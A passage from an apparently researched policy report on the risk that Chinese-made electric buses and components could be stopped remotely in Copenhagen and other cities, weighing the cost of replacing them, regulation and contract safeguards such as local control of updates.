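| Four equal makers, with all the risk in one shared component | 1% | 100% | 1% | 1% of the fleet |

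The average loss is about six buses a year in every row. Splitting the fleet equally among four makers makes failures more frequent than buying from one, but each failure is smaller. The fleet would lose more than 40% of its buses only if two of the four makers failed in the same year.

Reducing the chance of a very large loss is worthwhile because a city can cope with losing a quarter of its buses by running fewer trips and borrowing vehicles, but coping with the loss of nearly half is much harder. Spare buses may not help, since Movia's operators mostly use the same model for spares as for regular service, according to the City of Copenhagen.

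The calculation also assumes that every maker is equally risky. If a city replaces some of its buses with less secure ones, its average loss goes up. A region-wide limit can also allow local concentration, because one contract often uses a single model on all its routes. A suburb could depend entirely on Yutong even if Yutong made only 25% of the region's buses, so Norway is right to ask about regional limits.

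Shared components are the biggest weakness of this strategy. *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (Bitsikas, Veara and Ranganathan, 2025) reported weaknesses in the mobile connections of two Tesla models. Tesla replied that some might involve components from the modem suppliers Quectel and Qualcomm, so other carmakers that use similar components could have the same problems. The tests involved cars, but connected buses need modems too. Buyers should ask who supplies the modem, the battery controller and the update service, and calculate each supplier's share of the fleet as well as each bus maker's.

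### Chinese parts in European buses

In Københavns Kommune's *Politikersvar til Niels E. Bjerrum (A) vedr. omkostninger for København* (2025), Movia wrote that a bus typically has 3,000 to 4,000 components and that several European makers use Chinese ones, including the main battery. This is a reasonable objection to a rule based only on the brand of the bus.

Volvo's Norwegian bus company replied that its buses contain little Chinese content, but its calculation left out the batteries, according to Solberg (2026), *Avviser at europeiske busser er sterkt avhengige av kinesiske komponenter*. That is a large omission because the battery is one of the most expensive parts of an electric bus. EY expects European factories to meet only 3% of demand for the main type of bus battery by 2030. Buying European buses will therefore do little in the near term to protect a city from a shortage of Chinese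 batteries.

Counting parts by country of origin is less useful for judging the risk of a remote stop. A battery cell can't receive an order over the mobile network, but the controller that connects the battery to the motor might. A bus with Chinese cells could be fairly safe if a trustworthy European company writes the controller's firmware and nobody else can change it. If a Chinese supplier can update the controller remotely, a European bus carries much the same risk of a remote stop as a Chinese one.

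European makers may still have an advantage. Norway's National Security Authority thinks there is more scope for hostile activity when nearly the whole supply chain, especially its later stages, is in a country that has no security cooperation with Norway or is controlled by that country's companies. A maker that combines the software and tests the finished bus has a better chance of noticing a bad component.

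### What it would cost to stop buying Chinese buses

Movia estimated in August 2025 that a European electric bus costs up to 25% more to buy and use than a Chinese one. Buses make up only 16 to 18% of an operator's costs, so switching to European buses would add about 2.2 to 4.5% to the total.

Press reports put the extra cost at 13 to 26 million kroner a year (about €1.7 to 3.5 million). This covers only the City of Copenhagen's share of routes that use or will use Chinese buses. Operating those routes costs about 581 million kroner in the 2027 budget, so the extra cost is 2.2 to 4.5% of that, which matches the other estimate.

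Movia paid its operators 3.4 billion kroner in 2024. Applying the same percentages to that sum gives 75 to 153 million kroner a year for the whole region. This is an upper limit, because some routes already use European buses.

European buses have also arrived late. In 2024, Movia fined its operators more than 5 million Danish kroner in total for delays of up to two months in the Køge and Hillerød areas. The Chinese makers Yutong and BYD delivered on time and offered better battery warranties. Norway's roads administration also cites high prices, a lack of models and dependence on Chinese suppliers as reasons why electric buses may cost 2 million Norwegian kroner more than expected (Solberg, 2026, *Elbusser kan bli to millioner kroner dyrere enn ventet*).

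Time is a bigger obstacle than money. Movia's contracts can last 14 years, and it can't make operators replace their buses before a contract ends. The first contracts that use Chinese buses end in April 2029 at the earliest, and the last could run until summer 2041. A ban on new Chinese buses in 2026 could therefore leave some existing ones in service for another 15 years.

Movia isn't sure whether it may choose buses by origin. A 2024 EU regulation lets public buyers favour electric buses based on where the last substantial stage of production took place. But Danish law limits how far local authorities can pursue foreign policy, so Movia asked the Danish appeals board whether it first needs a declaration from parliament.

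The EU rule also doesn't reliably show who controls the software. Buyers can't use it to reject a Chinese company's bus that was finished in the EU. Yet buses from the Dutch company Ebusco that are assembled in China could count as Chinese.

Some Swedish transit authorities, including those for Stockholm and Gothenburg, have in effect excluded Chinese buses by requiring independent audits to show that makers don't use forced labour. Movia doubts that auditors could carry out acceptable checks in China. The requirement wasn't designed to prevent remote stops, but it shows that an exclusion is possible in practice.

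### American and European restrictions

The main US rule on connected vehicles doesn't cover city buses or trains, because it applies only to road vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). It could apply to a small driverless shuttle. The US Commerce Department issued the rule in January 2025 to keep certain Chinese and Russian connection equipment and software, including automated driving software, out of these lighter vehicles. The software limits begin with model year 2027 and the hardware limits with model year 2030. The department planned a separate rule for heavier vehicles, but none is known to have taken effect by late 2026.

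Since December 2021, a different law has generally barred American transit agencies from using federal transit funds to buy buses or rail cars from companies that are based in China or under Chinese ownership or control. Some earlier rail contracts are exempt, and cities can still buy these vehicles with their own money. The law applies to the vehicle's manufacturer, so it doesn't prevent another manufacturer from using a Chinese battery controller.

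In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a broader measure, a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU identify high-risk suppliers and restrict their components in critical sectors. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, and it is not known to have become law by late 2026.

The same month, national cyber security authorities worked with the Commission to complete an EU-wide study of connected vehicles and their supply chains, the NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026). The study recommends protective measures but doesn't itself ban any supplier.

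Restrictions on components fit driverless vehicles better than rules about the vehicle's origin. For example, *Førerløse biler med teknologi fra Kina på vej til København* (Sjöberg, 2026) reports that a Danish company plans to run driverless cars in Copenhagen with Chinese driving technology. A buyer that checked only the company's nationality would miss the software that controls the car.

### Contract terms or a ban?

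Movia said it would strengthen its contracts by seeking clearer terms on remote access, updates and incident reporting, although EY's review gave it no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cyber security risk. In *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*, Hemmer-Hansen (2026) connects Movia's plans for tighter security with Ruter's test.

The most valuable contract term is local control of updates. It should require the operator's signature on any change to the bus's critical controllers. The operator needs this control most when the maker stops cooperating, and it can keep working then if engineers have already built and tested it.

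That promise is much easier to check if the operator has a right to test the buses. The operator should be able to pick any bus from its fleet, have an independent laboratory examine it and repeat the test after major updates. The contract should also permit the laboratory to read the firmware, to avoid disputes about whether the law allows it.

Access to source code can help if the maker goes bankrupt or leaves the market. An independent company can hold a copy and release it under agreed conditions. But the code is almost useless if the bus accepts only firmware signed by the maker. The operator also needs the tools to build the firmware and a secure way to replace the maker's keys. The laboratory should try building the firmware and replacing the keys on one bus before the city pays for the rest.

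Under Regulation 155, the maker reports yearly to the approval authority, but not to the bus operator. A contract could fill this gap by requiring the maker to warn the operator within 24 hours of a break-in at its update service, even if no bus has failed. The same duty should apply to the maker's suppliers.

If a vendor withdraws, the operator also needs spare parts, repair manuals and buses that can run without the vendor's servers. A vendor that is bankrupt or under sanctions may be unable to provide these, even if it promised to, so the operator should get the most important ones when the buses are delivered.

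These terms have limits. A Danish court can order a maker to pay damages, but that won't get 262 stopped buses moving, and a foreign government in a conflict may not care about the maker's contract. Movia's operators choose the buses, so they would need the same terms in their own contracts with the makers. For buses already in service, Movia would have to negotiate changes and might have to pay for them. Negotiating should still be quicker than waiting until 2041.

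The cost could be modest if several cities share a laboratory. If ten engineers cost 1.2 million Danish kroner each a year, the total of 12 million would be slightly less than the lowest estimate for replacing Chinese buses in Copenhagen alone. That total excludes anything extra that manufacturers charge for accepting the terms.

A government can impose controls and still buy Chinese buses, as Singapore does. Its transport authority checks every software update in advance. EconoTimes reports that the authority has ordered 100 electric buses, for about S$43.9 million, from a group of companies that includes Yutong. The test results are unpublished, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

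A ban makes most sense when a maker refuses these terms, or when the operator cannot reliably check that the maker has met them. That test should apply to European makers too. The case for excluding a supplier under a hostile government's influence is stronger for driverless buses, because they need a permanent connection and frequent updates to driving software that is too complicated for a laboratory to check thoroughly.
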